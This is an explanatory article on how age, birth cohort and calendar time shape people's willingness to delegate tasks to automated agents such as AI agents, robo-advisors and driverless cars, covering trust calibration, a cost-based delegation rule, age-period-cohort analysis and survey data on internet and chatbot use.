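# Age and cohort differences in willingness to delegate tasks to automated agents

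## Delegation, trust and reliance

Delegation to an automated agent means handing a task or decision to a machine or program that then carries it out. A passenger delegates the driving to a driverless car, which has no human supervising from inside. A saver delegates investment choices to a robo-advisor, a service that chooses or manages a portfolio by algorithm, with or without a human adviser. An office worker might have an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions for its user, book a trip. A person who asks a chatbot which fund to buy is getting advice rather than delegating, because they still have to make the decision and buy the fund.

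Age groups differ in how readily they delegate to automated agents, and perhaps also in how well they judge what those agents can do. Many measures peak in middle adulthood rather than declining steadily with age, and what people say they would delegate is often a poor predictor of what they do delegate. Both patterns matter for forecasting how fast AI agents will spread and for estimating who will rely on them when they are wrong.

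### From advice to full delegation

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also classifies automation by the type of work a system does, which may be gathering information, analysing it, choosing among options or carrying out the choice.

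Four steps are enough for most purposes.

| Step | What the system does | What the person still does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Answers, drafts, recommends | Decides and acts | Chatbot |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Says yes or no | AI agent that asks before it pays; robo-advisor that proposes trades |
| Acts within limits | Acts unasked inside set bounds | Sets the bounds, deals with exceptions | Robo-advisor that manages a portfolio at a chosen level of risk; driver assistance, under constant watch |
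| Acts alone | Does the whole task | Names the goal, can at most watch or stop it | Driverless car |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver specifies in advance which actions need sign-off, and the agent does the rest without asking, so this level matches the table's third step, not its second. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before each action, while a weak one may run unattended on simple jobs. A person can therefore consider an agent very capable and still want it to ask before acting.

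An AI assistant, meaning a chatbot that answers and drafts but leaves the action to its user, is clearly on the first step. Robo-advisors span several steps. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin Robo Advisers*, in most cases the customer fills in an online questionnaire about goals, income and risk tolerance, and the service then creates and manages the portfolio. Other services only send an alert when the portfolio drifts from its target, and the customer makes the trade. *Robo-Advising*, by D'Acunto and Rossi, sorts these services by personalization, discretion, involvement and human interaction. Two surveys of "robo-advisor use" may therefore be counting quite different behaviors.

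Driver assistance fits the steps least well because it steers or brakes without asking, yet the driver must keep watching. The engineering standard for driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from level 0 to level 5. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, summarises levels 0 to 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and levels 4 and 5 as "system drives, you ride". PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, gives a local driverless taxi as its example of level 4. Such a taxi runs only in some places and conditions, but within them the passenger has nothing to do. Someone who switches on lane centring still has to supervise the car, so their use of it doesn't show whether they would ride in one with no driver.

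### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that the system will do the task well, while reliance is accepting the system's output or leaving the task to it. *Trust in automation*, the review by Lee and See that established this distinction for much of the field, treats trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the system and reliance as a behaviour several steps removed from that attitude. Other factors can intervene, so an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

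Calibration is how closely trust or reliance matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See distinguish it from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. If half the systems succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 90% of the time, someone who estimates a 70% success rate for every system will be about right on average, but their estimates won't show which systems are better.

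Overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, is relying on a system when it is wrong, or more than its reliability warrants. Underreliance, which they called disuse, is refusing to use a system when it would have done better than the person. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See's review gives examples of both problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

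A trusting temperament does not necessarily lead to overreliance on automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This single result does not show that trusting people are good monitors in general, but it does rule out using a trust questionnaire in place of a test of who catches errors.

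Stated willingness to delegate is also an unreliable measure of actual use. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on the same data-science task, which a large company had used in hiring. What participants said about delegating was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but also produced invalid solutions more often. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The sample is small, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses. Still, the relation between attitude and behaviour was weak even with the tool and task held constant, and most surveys hold neither constant.

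### Trust against self-confidence

In the classic account of reliance, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, and take manual control when the reverse holds. The account goes back to Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, whose participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could switch each of three controllers between automatic and manual. They rated their trust and self-confidence over a series of trials, some with faults in the plant. A statistical model using the two ratings and a fixed bias for each individual accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the automatic controllers. The individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so even in the founding experiments the two ratings did not fully explain reliance.

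Later studies indicated that self-confidence plays a large part in whether people trust and rely on automation. Lee and See report that errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another study, experimenters built an automated system from participants' own behaviour so that its performance exactly matched theirs, yet participants had more confidence in themselves than in the system.

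Sources disagree on whether trust and self-confidence are related. Lee and See cite an analysis in which trust in a controller was independent of self-confidence. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) argues that self-confidence is closely related to actual ability and so is probably related to trust as well. If trust and self-confidence rise and fall together, groups may differ considerably in both ratings but hardly at all in the gap between them, which is all that matters in the classic account.

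*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that tracked the two beliefs from trial to trial. 240 US adults spotted grammar errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, working with what appeared to be a single AI system. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate of how likely the AI was to be right next time.

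Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but by too little. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the change Bayes' rule prescribes, given how firmly the participant had held the earlier belief, and found that people moved about half as far (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be full updating). Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief about three points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy in grammar had no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality. That is severe, since a participant who knows only that the same system does all three tasks has some reason to expect its quality to carry over.

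In the joint estimate by Biswas and colleagues, a ten-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. They conclude that belief in the AI matters more, but the two coefficients differ in size by little more than the standard error of either. The older account, in which people compare their trust in the AI with their self-confidence, still holds, but it needs correcting because that trust comes partly from earlier encounters, some of them with quite different tasks.

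People probably learn less about an automated agent's performance outside the laboratory. These participants saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves, but a person who never rides in a driverless car doesn't see how it would have driven. As Lee and See point out, people usually have to rely on automation that carries out actions before they can observe it, so a small difference in initial trust may lead one person to use a system and come to trust it more, while another keeps manual control and learns nothing about it. A modest initial gap between two groups could widen in this way even if neither group misjudged the evidence it saw.

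### A rule for deciding

Comparing trust with self-confidence leaves out effort and money. Suppose a task costs L if it goes wrong. A person who does it alone spends effort worth cS and expects to succeed with probability qS, for an expected cost of cS + (1 − qS)·L. A person who delegates spends cM on checking the result and k on learning the tool, and expects the agent to succeed with probability qA, for a cost of cM + k + (1 − qA)·L. Delegating is the cheaper course when

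(qA − qS)·L + cS − cM − k > 0.

The classic account is the special case in which the three costs are zero. Trust enters only through qA, and self-confidence only through qS.

A traveller is deciding whether to let an AI agent book a trip, and a wrong booking would cost her $300. She puts the agent's chance of getting it right at 0.95 and her own at 0.98, values the effort saved at $40, and expects to spend $5 worth of time on checking and $20 worth on learning to use the agent. The agent's lower accuracy contributes −0.03 × $300, or −$9, so the net value of delegating is −9 + 40 − 5 − 20 = +$6. She therefore delegates, even though she trusts the agent less than herself. If learning to use the agent took $50 worth of time, the net value would fall to −$24 and she would decline.

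More trust would not have changed her mind either, because the sum is still −$9 with a perfect agent (qA = 1) and k at $50. A researcher who saw one traveller delegate and the other refuse might attribute the difference to trust, even though both hold exactly the same beliefs about the agent. People can differ in whether they delegate without differing in trust, and any of the rule's terms may differ with age.

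The person pays k only once but gets the other $26 of benefit with every booking, so even the $50 tool pays for itself on the second trip. When she has more confidence in herself than in the agent, higher stakes make delegation less attractive. With k at $20, the traveller who delegates a booking where a mistake costs $300 would make the booking herself if a mistake cost more than $500.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a fuller version of the simple rule for employees, in which checking also catches errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time, and its user notices half of its mistakes and redoes those tasks with a 98% chance of success, together they succeed about 95% of the time. In the simple rule, qA is best read as that joint success rate, with the occasional redoing counted in cM. Someone who is good at spotting errors therefore has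 more reason to delegate than someone who has the same opinion of the agent but is worse at spotting them.

In that model the best choice is normally all or nothing, and a very small change in ability can move a person from manual work to delegation. The change would be more gradual across a population because people have different thresholds, but a large difference in behaviour may still come from a small difference in costs or beliefs. Mistaken beliefs shift the thresholds, so workers who overrate the AI delegate too much and quality falls over a wider range of cases. More workers stay with manual work when they underrate it.

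Huang and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with one clinician's results on 38 diagnostic cases. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% and spent about a third less time on each case. One clinician is weak evidence, but the result resembles the travel example in that some accuracy was lost and a good deal of effort was saved. Whether that was worthwhile depends on L, which a patient may set higher than the clinician does.

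### Age, cohort and period

Age groups can differ, and change over time, for three reasons. An age effect is a difference due to how old a person is. A cohort effect is a lasting difference due to when a person was born. A period effect is a change that reaches all ages at about the same time, such as one caused by the arrival of a new kind of product. Surveys usually group cohorts into generations: Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964), Gen X (1965–1980), Millennials (1981–1996) and Gen Z (1997–2012). Everyone who turned 70 in 2026 was born in 1956, so researchers cannot separate age effects from cohort effects using a survey from a single year.

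## Separating age, birth cohort and calendar time

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds 70-year-olds less willing than 30-year-olds to let an AI agent pay a bill. That survey alone cannot show whether the gap is an age effect or a cohort effect, and the two lead to different forecasts. If people become warier as they age, today's 30-year-olds will be wary in 2066, but if the gap reflects when people were born, they will still be as willing as they are now.

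### Two equations, three unknowns

Repeating the survey in later years looks like the remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Take the simplest case, in which willingness Y changes in straight lines: by a points for each year of age, p points for each calendar year and c points for each later year of birth. Leaving out a constant,

Y = a·age + p·year + c·birth year.

Age is year minus birth year, so this reduces to

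Y = (a + p)·year + (c − a)·birth year.

With enough surveys, a researcher can estimate a + p and c − a very precisely, but these two values are not enough to determine the three unknowns a, p and c. Adding any amount s to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves both values unchanged. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows this in a more general form.

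Each familiar study design measures one combination of the effects. Following the same people over time gives a + p per year, because they grow a year older with each calendar year. Comparing people of different ages in a single survey gives a − c per year of age. Comparing this year's 30-year-olds with those of ten years ago gives p + c per year, which adds no new information because it equals (a + p) − (a − c).

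The psychologist Julia Rohrer illustrates the problem in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) with invented data whose true effects are +0.4 points per year of age, −0.3 per calendar year and +0.5 per year of birth. A single survey of this population would show the outcome falling by 0.1 points with each year of age, while a study that followed individuals would show it rising by 0.1. Neither estimate is close to the true age effect of +0.4, and the survey's has the wrong sign.

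Rohrer points out that a bigger sample would not help separate the effects of age, cohort and calendar time, even if it included everyone in a population, observed for their whole lives. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) explains the same problem in statistical terms. Many combinations of linear trends fit any dataset equally well, and the data give no grounds for choosing among them.

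Bends in the trends are easier to separate. If the three effects add up without interacting, repeated surveys can show where each one departs from a straight line. A jump in one year that reaches every age group, for instance, must be a period effect. This helps with measures that peak in middle adulthood, but the slope underneath the bend remains unknown. Take an age curve that peaks at 45 and is one point lower at 35 and 55. Adding an upward slope of 0.3 points per year of age moves the peak to 60, and the new curve fits the data just as well once the researcher adjusts the period and cohort slopes to match.

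### What the usual assumptions cost

Researchers have to add an assumption to separate the three effects. The table applies the simplest assumptions to Rohrer's invented data, with effects in points per year. All four rows fit those data perfectly.

| Assumption | Age effect | Period effect | Cohort effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true values) | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| No cohort effect | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
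| No period effect | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| No age effect | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

People often set one of the three effects to zero without noticing. If they attribute an age gap in a single survey to ageing, they assume that birth cohort makes no difference. Following the same individuals over time and attributing any change to ageing assumes no period effect, which is hard to defend for anything to do with AI in the 2020s. Which effect is set to zero can change the conclusion. In research on autism rates, where the same arithmetic applies, *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* cites a critic who noticed that the method used in one such analysis could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

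A seemingly milder option is to assume that two neighbouring groups, such as the two youngest age groups, have the same effect. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) warns that such constraints change the estimates and need a theoretical basis. If the age effect is a straight line, assuming that any two neighbouring age groups are equal implies that age has no effect at all, so an assumption about people in their twenties also determines the estimate for people in their seventies.

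Two popular methods, the intrinsic estimator and the hierarchical age–period–cohort model, estimate all three effects without requiring the researcher to choose an assumption. Rohrer objects that both methods still impose one, and that identifying it takes considerable work. In typical data, the hierarchical model produces estimates with no linear cohort trend.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* applies a related model to nearly 60 years of US census data. The model predicts that 38% of a set of young adults would be married if they all had whatever is particular to Millennials, compared with 68% if they had whatever is particular to people born before 1946. Predicted rates of moving house hardly differ between generations. Given Rohrer's objection, the marriage result is more persuasive, because the method tends to flatten cohort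 trends and still found a large one. The same tendency could explain why it found no trend in moving.

Another approach is to measure the causes that a time variable stands for. If calendar time affected the use of AI agents only through their price and reliability, a researcher who had measured both could estimate the period effect, and from it the age and cohort effects. But a single unmeasured cause, such as news coverage, would bias all three estimates.

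The sociologists Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship developed bounding analysis, which needs weaker assumptions and which Rohrer favours in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*. The researcher assumes only what seems safe, such as the direction of an effect, and reports every solution consistent with those assumptions. In the invented data, assuming only that the outcome doesn't rise with calendar time implies an age effect of at least +0.1, with no upper limit. Adding the assumption that the cohort effect is no larger than +0.6 narrows the age effect to between +0.1 and +0.5. A range is less satisfying than a single estimate, but readers can see which assumptions produced it and decide whether to accept them.

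### Does a stable age gap rule out cohort?

Hauk's doctoral dissertation (2018) combined 144 studies of age and technology acceptance, work that also appeared with Hüffmeier and Krumm as *Ready to be a Silver Surfer?* On standard questionnaires, older people expected technologies to be harder to use and less useful, and reported weaker intentions to use them. These relationships held whether use was mandatory or voluntary. They were also stable over time, which Hauk, Hüffmeier and Krumm took as evidence against a mere cohort effect.

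When Hauk put all the variables into one model, age was linked to expected usefulness and intention only indirectly, through ease of use, and the age effects varied with the type of technology. These results suggest that older people expected technology to be harder to use, and so thought it less useful and had weaker intentions to use it, but were not less interested in technology as such. The model assumes this causal order, though, since the data are correlations between questionnaire answers.

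The argument from stability does not rule out a steady cohort effect, which could also keep the correlation with age the same for decades. Within a single survey, that correlation measures a − c, the age effect minus the cohort effect, so its stability shows only that this difference has not changed. For example, people aged 30 and 60 were born 30 years apart whether they answered in 1995 or in 2015. If ease with technology rises slightly and by the same amount with each birth year, the gap between the two age groups stays the same.

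A stable age gap does count against a one-off break, in which people who grew up before computers differ from everyone born later, but only if the surveys span a long period. If the break came at birth year 1965, 60-year-olds would fall on the early side in every survey up to 2024, six years after Hauk's dissertation, and 30-year-olds would fall on the late side from 1995 onwards. The gap between them would look stable for three decades and then disappear.

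Hauk's result is useful for forecasting because it is evidence against the idea that the age gap was already closing by itself as technology became ordinary. But it cannot show whether people who are 30 now will be as reluctant at 60 as today's 60-year-olds are.

### The internet as a precedent

Studies that followed birth cohorts through the spread of the internet offer better evidence. *Digital inclusion in later life* (Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall, 2018) used six waves of the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, from 2002 to 2012, to track frequent internet use among people aged 50 and over. Use rose faster in the younger cohorts. In the older ones it rose at first and then began to decline, and poor health was a key factor.

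That decline is informative because birth year is fixed, so change within a cohort is a + p. It is safe to assume that calendar time raised internet use between 2002 and 2012, as connections got cheaper and more services moved online. If use still fell in the oldest cohorts, their age effect must have been negative and larger than the calendar-time effect. This inference requires an assumption about the direction of the calendar-time effect, but not its size. It also assumes that the direction was the same for the oldest people as for everyone else, which could be wrong if, say, websites became harder for them to use.

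Other surveys also show that older people's internet use changes over time. In *From Online to Offline and Vice Versa* (König and Seifert, 2020), a study of 34,149 people aged 50 and over in 13 European countries, the share using the internet rose only from 51% in 2013 to 53% in 2015, while 6% had used it in the past but not recently. In the United States, *Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations* (Raichur, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) found that use among people who were 51 or older in 2002 grew from 30% that year to 53% in 2016, and grew faster in the younger age groups.

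*Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to separate all three effects. It combines three national surveys covering 2010 to 2022, with about 218,000 observations of people aged 45 and over. In these data, not using the internet became more common with age and less common over calendar time. Differences between cohorts were less consistent across surveys.

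Their main method was the hierarchical model, which they acknowledge can pull the cohort trend towards zero, so weak cohort differences were to be expected. They therefore added a bounding analysis, which reproduced the age and period patterns. But because they assumed for that analysis that non-use rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later cohorts, it does not independently confirm the direction of those patterns.

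The bounding analysis does add a bend in the cohort trend, which doesn't depend on any assumption about slopes. People born between 1950 and the mid-1950s were more likely to be offline than people born just before or just after. Zhang and Ma attribute this to the Great Famine and the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted their schooling at an age when few could make it up later. If they are right, this is a true cohort effect unrelated to growing up around computers.

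Education is also linked to internet use in England. Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults*, tested many possible explanations for the decline in internet use with age and found that only cognitive ability, education and employment status were robustly associated with it. Most people finish their education when young, so differences in education between age groups are mainly cohort differences, while retirement and much cognitive decline come with age. The age gap in internet use therefore probably reflects both age and cohort effects, and no single survey can show how much each contributes.

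### Did the chatbot gap close?

The record for AI is much shorter. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's figures for the share of US adults who ever use AI chatbots.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Rise in percentage points | 11 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
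| Rise in log-odds | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The odds of use are the share of users divided by the share of non-users, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise from 10% to 18% is about the same size on the log-odds scale as a rise from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. Whether the gap between the youngest and oldest groups closed therefore depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

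| Youngest against oldest | 2024 | 2026 | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 43 | 43 | Unchanged |
| Ratio of users, young to old | 4.6 | 2.9 | Narrowed |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.2 | 1.9 | Narrowed |
| Ratio of non-users, old to young | 2.0 | 2.3 | Widened |

All four rows are correct. Percentage points show how many more people of each age now use chatbots. Log-odds are better for judging whether the same influence affected every age group equally, because a group already near 100% has little room to rise in percentage points. In log-odds, chatbot use rose by almost the same amount in the three older groups, and by little more than half as much among the under-30s.

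German data on internet access have the same ambiguity. Huxhold, Hees and Webster (2020), in *Towards bridging the grey digital divide*, compared adults aged 40 to 85 in 2002 and 2014. Access grew from 29% to 74% over that period. The age gap did not change significantly on the log-odds scale, but the older groups gained more in proportional terms. Huxhold and colleagues counted the proportional result as support for their hypothesis that age differences had shrunk, although the log-odds result in the same table does not support it.

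Calendar time accounts for most of the rise in chatbot use. The share of US adults using chatbots grew from 33% to 49% in two years, or 8 points a year. The mix of ages hardly changes in that time, so 8 is a rough estimate of p + c, the yearly effects of calendar time and birth cohort combined. The youngest and oldest groups differ by 43 points in use and about 50 years in average age, so a − c, the age effect minus the cohort effect, is about −0.9 points per year of age. If calendar time had no effect, c would be 8 and a about 7, and 15 years of ageing would raise a person's chance of using a chatbot by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The −0.9 could be due entirely to age, entirely to cohort or to any mixture of the two.

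Pew also changed the question between the two years. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and put the question only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The 2026 figures are for people who say they ever use one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the change in wording may hide part of the rise. The 2024 restriction may instead exaggerate the rise, because people who didn't recognise the term had no chance to report any use. Even in 2026 only 70% of people aged 65 and over had heard of chatbots, against 95% of those under 30, so the restriction could explain some of the oldest group's apparent catching up.

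The Chinese surveys have a similar problem. In one of them, internet non-use fell faster after 2014, but in 2016 the survey also replaced its single question on internet use with separate questions about phones and computers. People who went online only by phone may not have reported it until they were asked about phones.

### Survey errors that vary with age

Online surveys miss people who are not online, and most of those are old. Lancaster University's *New findings shed new light on ageing and the ‘digital divide’* reports that 97.7% of people in England aged 50 to 64 use the internet at least monthly, but only 65.7% of those aged 80 and over do. The charity Age UK (2025) reports that 19% of people aged 65 and over in the UK go online less than once a month. If 23% of that whole age group used chatbots and none of the 19% did, a survey that reached only the other 81% would put chatbot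 use at 28%.

For measures of use, this error makes the age gap look smaller than it is. It can also create a false trend, because when a survey moves from telephone to web, the older people who use technology least drop out and those who remain seem to have caught up. The long series in Pew Research Center's *Internet use by age* used telephone polls until 2021, web and mail in 2023, and all three since 2024. Pew has found that on many topics people answer differently by telephone and online, so it cannot use most of its surveys from the late 1980s and early 2000s to compare generations at the same age.

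"Not sure" answers can produce an age gap in attitudes where there may be none. In the 2026 survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 20% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them personally for the better, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. But 29% of the older group were not sure, compared with 12% of the younger group. Among people who gave a definite opinion, 24% of the older group and 23% of the younger group were positive, which reverses the order. Both calculations are correct, but readers who see only the share of positive answers may mistake uncertainty for pessimism.

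Hypothetical questions are a further problem. Age may affect what people say they would do more than what they do, so an age gap in intentions can be poor evidence of an age gap in behaviour. *Attitudes towards digital health technology* surveyed people with chronic kidney disease and found that younger patients expressed stronger intentions to use digital tools for their care. Age explained about 5% of the variation in intentions, but intentions explained about 1% of the variation in actual use, which was not statistically significant.

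Finally, generation labels are often too broad, and they can make a finding about age look like one about cohort. In *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, Cohen, writing for a group of social scientists, complained that the labels are confusing and their lengths of 16 to 19 years arbitrary. For example, the Chinese adults born in the early to mid-1950s all fall within the Baby Boomer birth years, but an average over the whole 19 years would have hidden most of what sets them apart. Pew now compares generations only when it has data on each of them at the same stage of life.

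In 2026, "Gen Z adults" and "adults aged 18 to 29" are almost exactly the same people. A report can use either label for the same figures, but only "Gen Z adults" suggests that the difference will last. The choice of group also affects what a repeated survey measures. Tracking Gen Z from 2024 to 2026 means following much the same people as they age, which measures the combined effects of age and calendar time (a + p). Tracking the under-30s means replacing the oldest members with new 18-year-olds each year, which measures the combined effects of calendar time and birth cohort (p + c).

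## Why willingness to delegate differs by age

Under the decision rule given earlier, delegating is worthwhile when

(qA − qS)·L + cS − cM − k > 0.

Here qA and qS are a person's estimates of the agent's and their own chances of success, and L is the loss if the task fails. The other terms measure the effort of doing the task alone (cS), checking the agent's work (cM) and learning to use the agent (k). Age has no term of its own, so if 70-year-olds delegate less than 40-year-olds, at least one of these six terms must differ between them. The gap should shrink as later cohorts reach 70 if it comes from lack of practice with computers, but not if it comes from having less time to recover from a financial loss.

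### Learning to use the agent

Older people expect technology to be harder to use, as Hauk's meta-analysis showed, and that expectation raises k. Yang, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Technology Acceptance in Older Adults*, pooled 41 studies of devices and services such as wearable monitors, remote consultations and fall detectors. The 11,574 participants had an average age of about 68. Their intention to use a technology correlated at 0.53 with how easy they thought it was to use and at 0.61 with how useful they thought it was. Part of each correlation may arise because people answered all the questions on the same questionnaire, and those who like a device may rate it well on everything.

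The average age of a sample made no significant difference to either correlation, so ease of use goes with intention about as closely in a sample averaging 58 as in one averaging 82. Age could still affect acceptance. If 80-year-olds find a device harder to use than 60-year-olds do, they will be less keen on it even if the correlation is the same at both ages. The studies had no young adults for comparison.

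People who will use an agent less often take longer to recover the cost of learning it. At a gain of $26 per booking, the traveller in the earlier example would need eight bookings to recover a $200 learning cost, or four years at two trips a year. People who learn to use an agent at work do so in paid hours and can then use it at home with little more to learn, an option retired people no longer have.

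Relatives can spare a person much of the effort of learning to use an agent. In the studies that Yang and colleagues pooled, intention to use a technology also correlated with social influence, meaning whether family, friends and carers thought the person should use it. The correlation was about 0.55, or 0.47 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. A daughter who recommends an agent may also install it and answer questions about it, so the correlation could reflect practical help as well as persuasion.

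### What people expect of the agent

Most people have to base their first opinion of an AI agent on other systems they have used. Biswas and colleagues found that such beliefs carry over even between quite different tasks. Older adults have less of this experience because far fewer of them use chatbots. Their expectations are not necessarily lower, but they rest more on news reports, relatives and older kinds of automation, such as telephone menus.

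Seeing the technology seems to change how people judge it. In the meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues, perceived usefulness correlated with intention at 0.71 in studies that showed participants a video or live demonstration before the questionnaire, and at 0.55 in the rest. People who have watched a device work may put more weight on their own judgement of it, but the comparison does not show that demonstrations made anyone keener. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which older adults thought better of automated vehicles after trying a simulator and a driverless shuttle.

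### Confidence in one's own skill

Years of practice make delegation less attractive by raising qS, but more attractive by making a person better at describing a job and spotting mistakes in the result. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the tool, and programmers have used enough different tools to show the difference.

In three experiments reported by MIT Sloan, inexperienced and recently hired developers were more likely to use Copilot, an early AI tool that suggested code as programmers typed. Output rose by 27% to 39% among recent hires and junior staff, compared with 8% to 13% among senior developers. Coding agents, which hand back a finished piece of work, show the opposite pattern. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of research on one such agent, reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted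 its code 6% more often. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for role, sector and seniority.

Experienced developers may accept more of an agent's work because they choose its tasks more carefully, so a high acceptance rate can go with quite limited delegation. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Core developers mainly delegated documentation and tests, while peripheral developers used agents for a wider range of work and tended to merge the result even when checks were incomplete. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers who had at least three years' experience. These developers planned the agent's work, supervised it closely and kept it away from core business logic.

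Experience is only loosely tied to age, since a 45-year-old who has just changed careers is a novice. Where experience does rise with age, it can combine with rising learning costs to make willingness to delegate peak in middle adulthood. Suppose that between the ages of 25 and 45, experience adds $20 to the value of delegating a task and learning costs rise by $8. Between 45 and 65, experience adds only $5 more and learning costs rise by another $20. The net value of delegating then rises by $12 up to 45 and falls by $15 afterwards, although neither influence peaks at 45.

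Skill can also decline without the person noticing. In *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?*, Mazzonna and Peracchi (2020) used a US survey that interviews people aged 50 and over every two years, and looked at those up to age 80 who handled their household's finances. At each interview, participants said whether their memory had improved, stayed the same or got worse since the last one. They then tried to recall a list of ten words, immediately and again a few minutes later. Mazzonna and Peracchi counted a fall of at least 20% in the combined score as a severe memory loss. Depending on the exact definition, 77% to 80% of people with such a loss said their memory was stable or better.

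Among people without a severe loss, 19% to 20% said their memory had got worse, so the self-ratings hardly distinguished the two groups. Noise in the test probably explains part of this. More than 60% of the sample had at least one "severe" loss during the study, and those people had started with above-average scores, as expected if some had done unusually well the first time by chance. Some of the people classed as unaware may therefore have had no real decline to notice.

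The financial results are harder to attribute to noise. Over two years, people who had a severe cognitive decline and did not report it lost more wealth than those who reported one, by roughly 6% of average wealth. The losses fell mainly on richer households active in the stock market. Mazzonna and Peracchi found no comparable loss when the unaware person did not make the household's financial decisions. They concluded in both the working paper and the version published in 2024 that the losses came from bad decisions, not from a sensible plan to sell investments.

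In the rule, these people still use a high qS after their real chance of success has fallen. For example, the traveller who refuses an agent because learning it would take $50 worth of time believes she books correctly 98% of the time. At that rate, the net value of delegating is −$24. If her true rate has dropped to 85%, the net value is (0.95 − 0.85) × $300 + 40 − 5 − 50 = +$15, so she is refusing an agent that would leave her better off. Mazzonna and Peracchi make the same point about financial advice, that people who know about their decline gain most from delegating, while those who don't know see no reason to. The calculation assumes she can still check the agent's work as well as before, but poorer memory might make that harder too.

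Severe memory loss became more common with age in these data, but people who had it were about as likely to be unaware of it at 80 as at 60. The share of people who overrate their memory still rises with age because more older people have had a severe loss.

### Effort and stakes

The value of the effort saved depends on how long a task takes and what the person's time is worth. Suppose the traveller values an hour at $40. The $40, $5 and $20 of effort in the original example are then 60 minutes for booking, 7.5 for checking and 30 for learning. Delegating saves her 22.5 minutes, worth $15, which is more than the $9 she expects to lose because the agent is less accurate. For a retired person who values an hour at $15, the same 22.5 minutes are worth less than $6, so booking without the agent is better. If poor eyesight made all three tasks take this person three times as long, the time saved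 would be worth about $17, and delegating would again be the better choice.

Retirement can thus make a person less willing to delegate, while failing health can make the same person more willing. Working parents with little free time may gain the most from an agent that books and buys, while a driverless car may save the most effort for people who can no longer drive safely. Yang and colleagues interpret Hauk's findings to mean that age lowers acceptance unless the technology meets older people's needs. Their own results loosely fit that interpretation. The correlation between usefulness and intention was 0.74 for equipment in homes and institutions, such as fall monitors, and 0.50 for online services and telemedicine.

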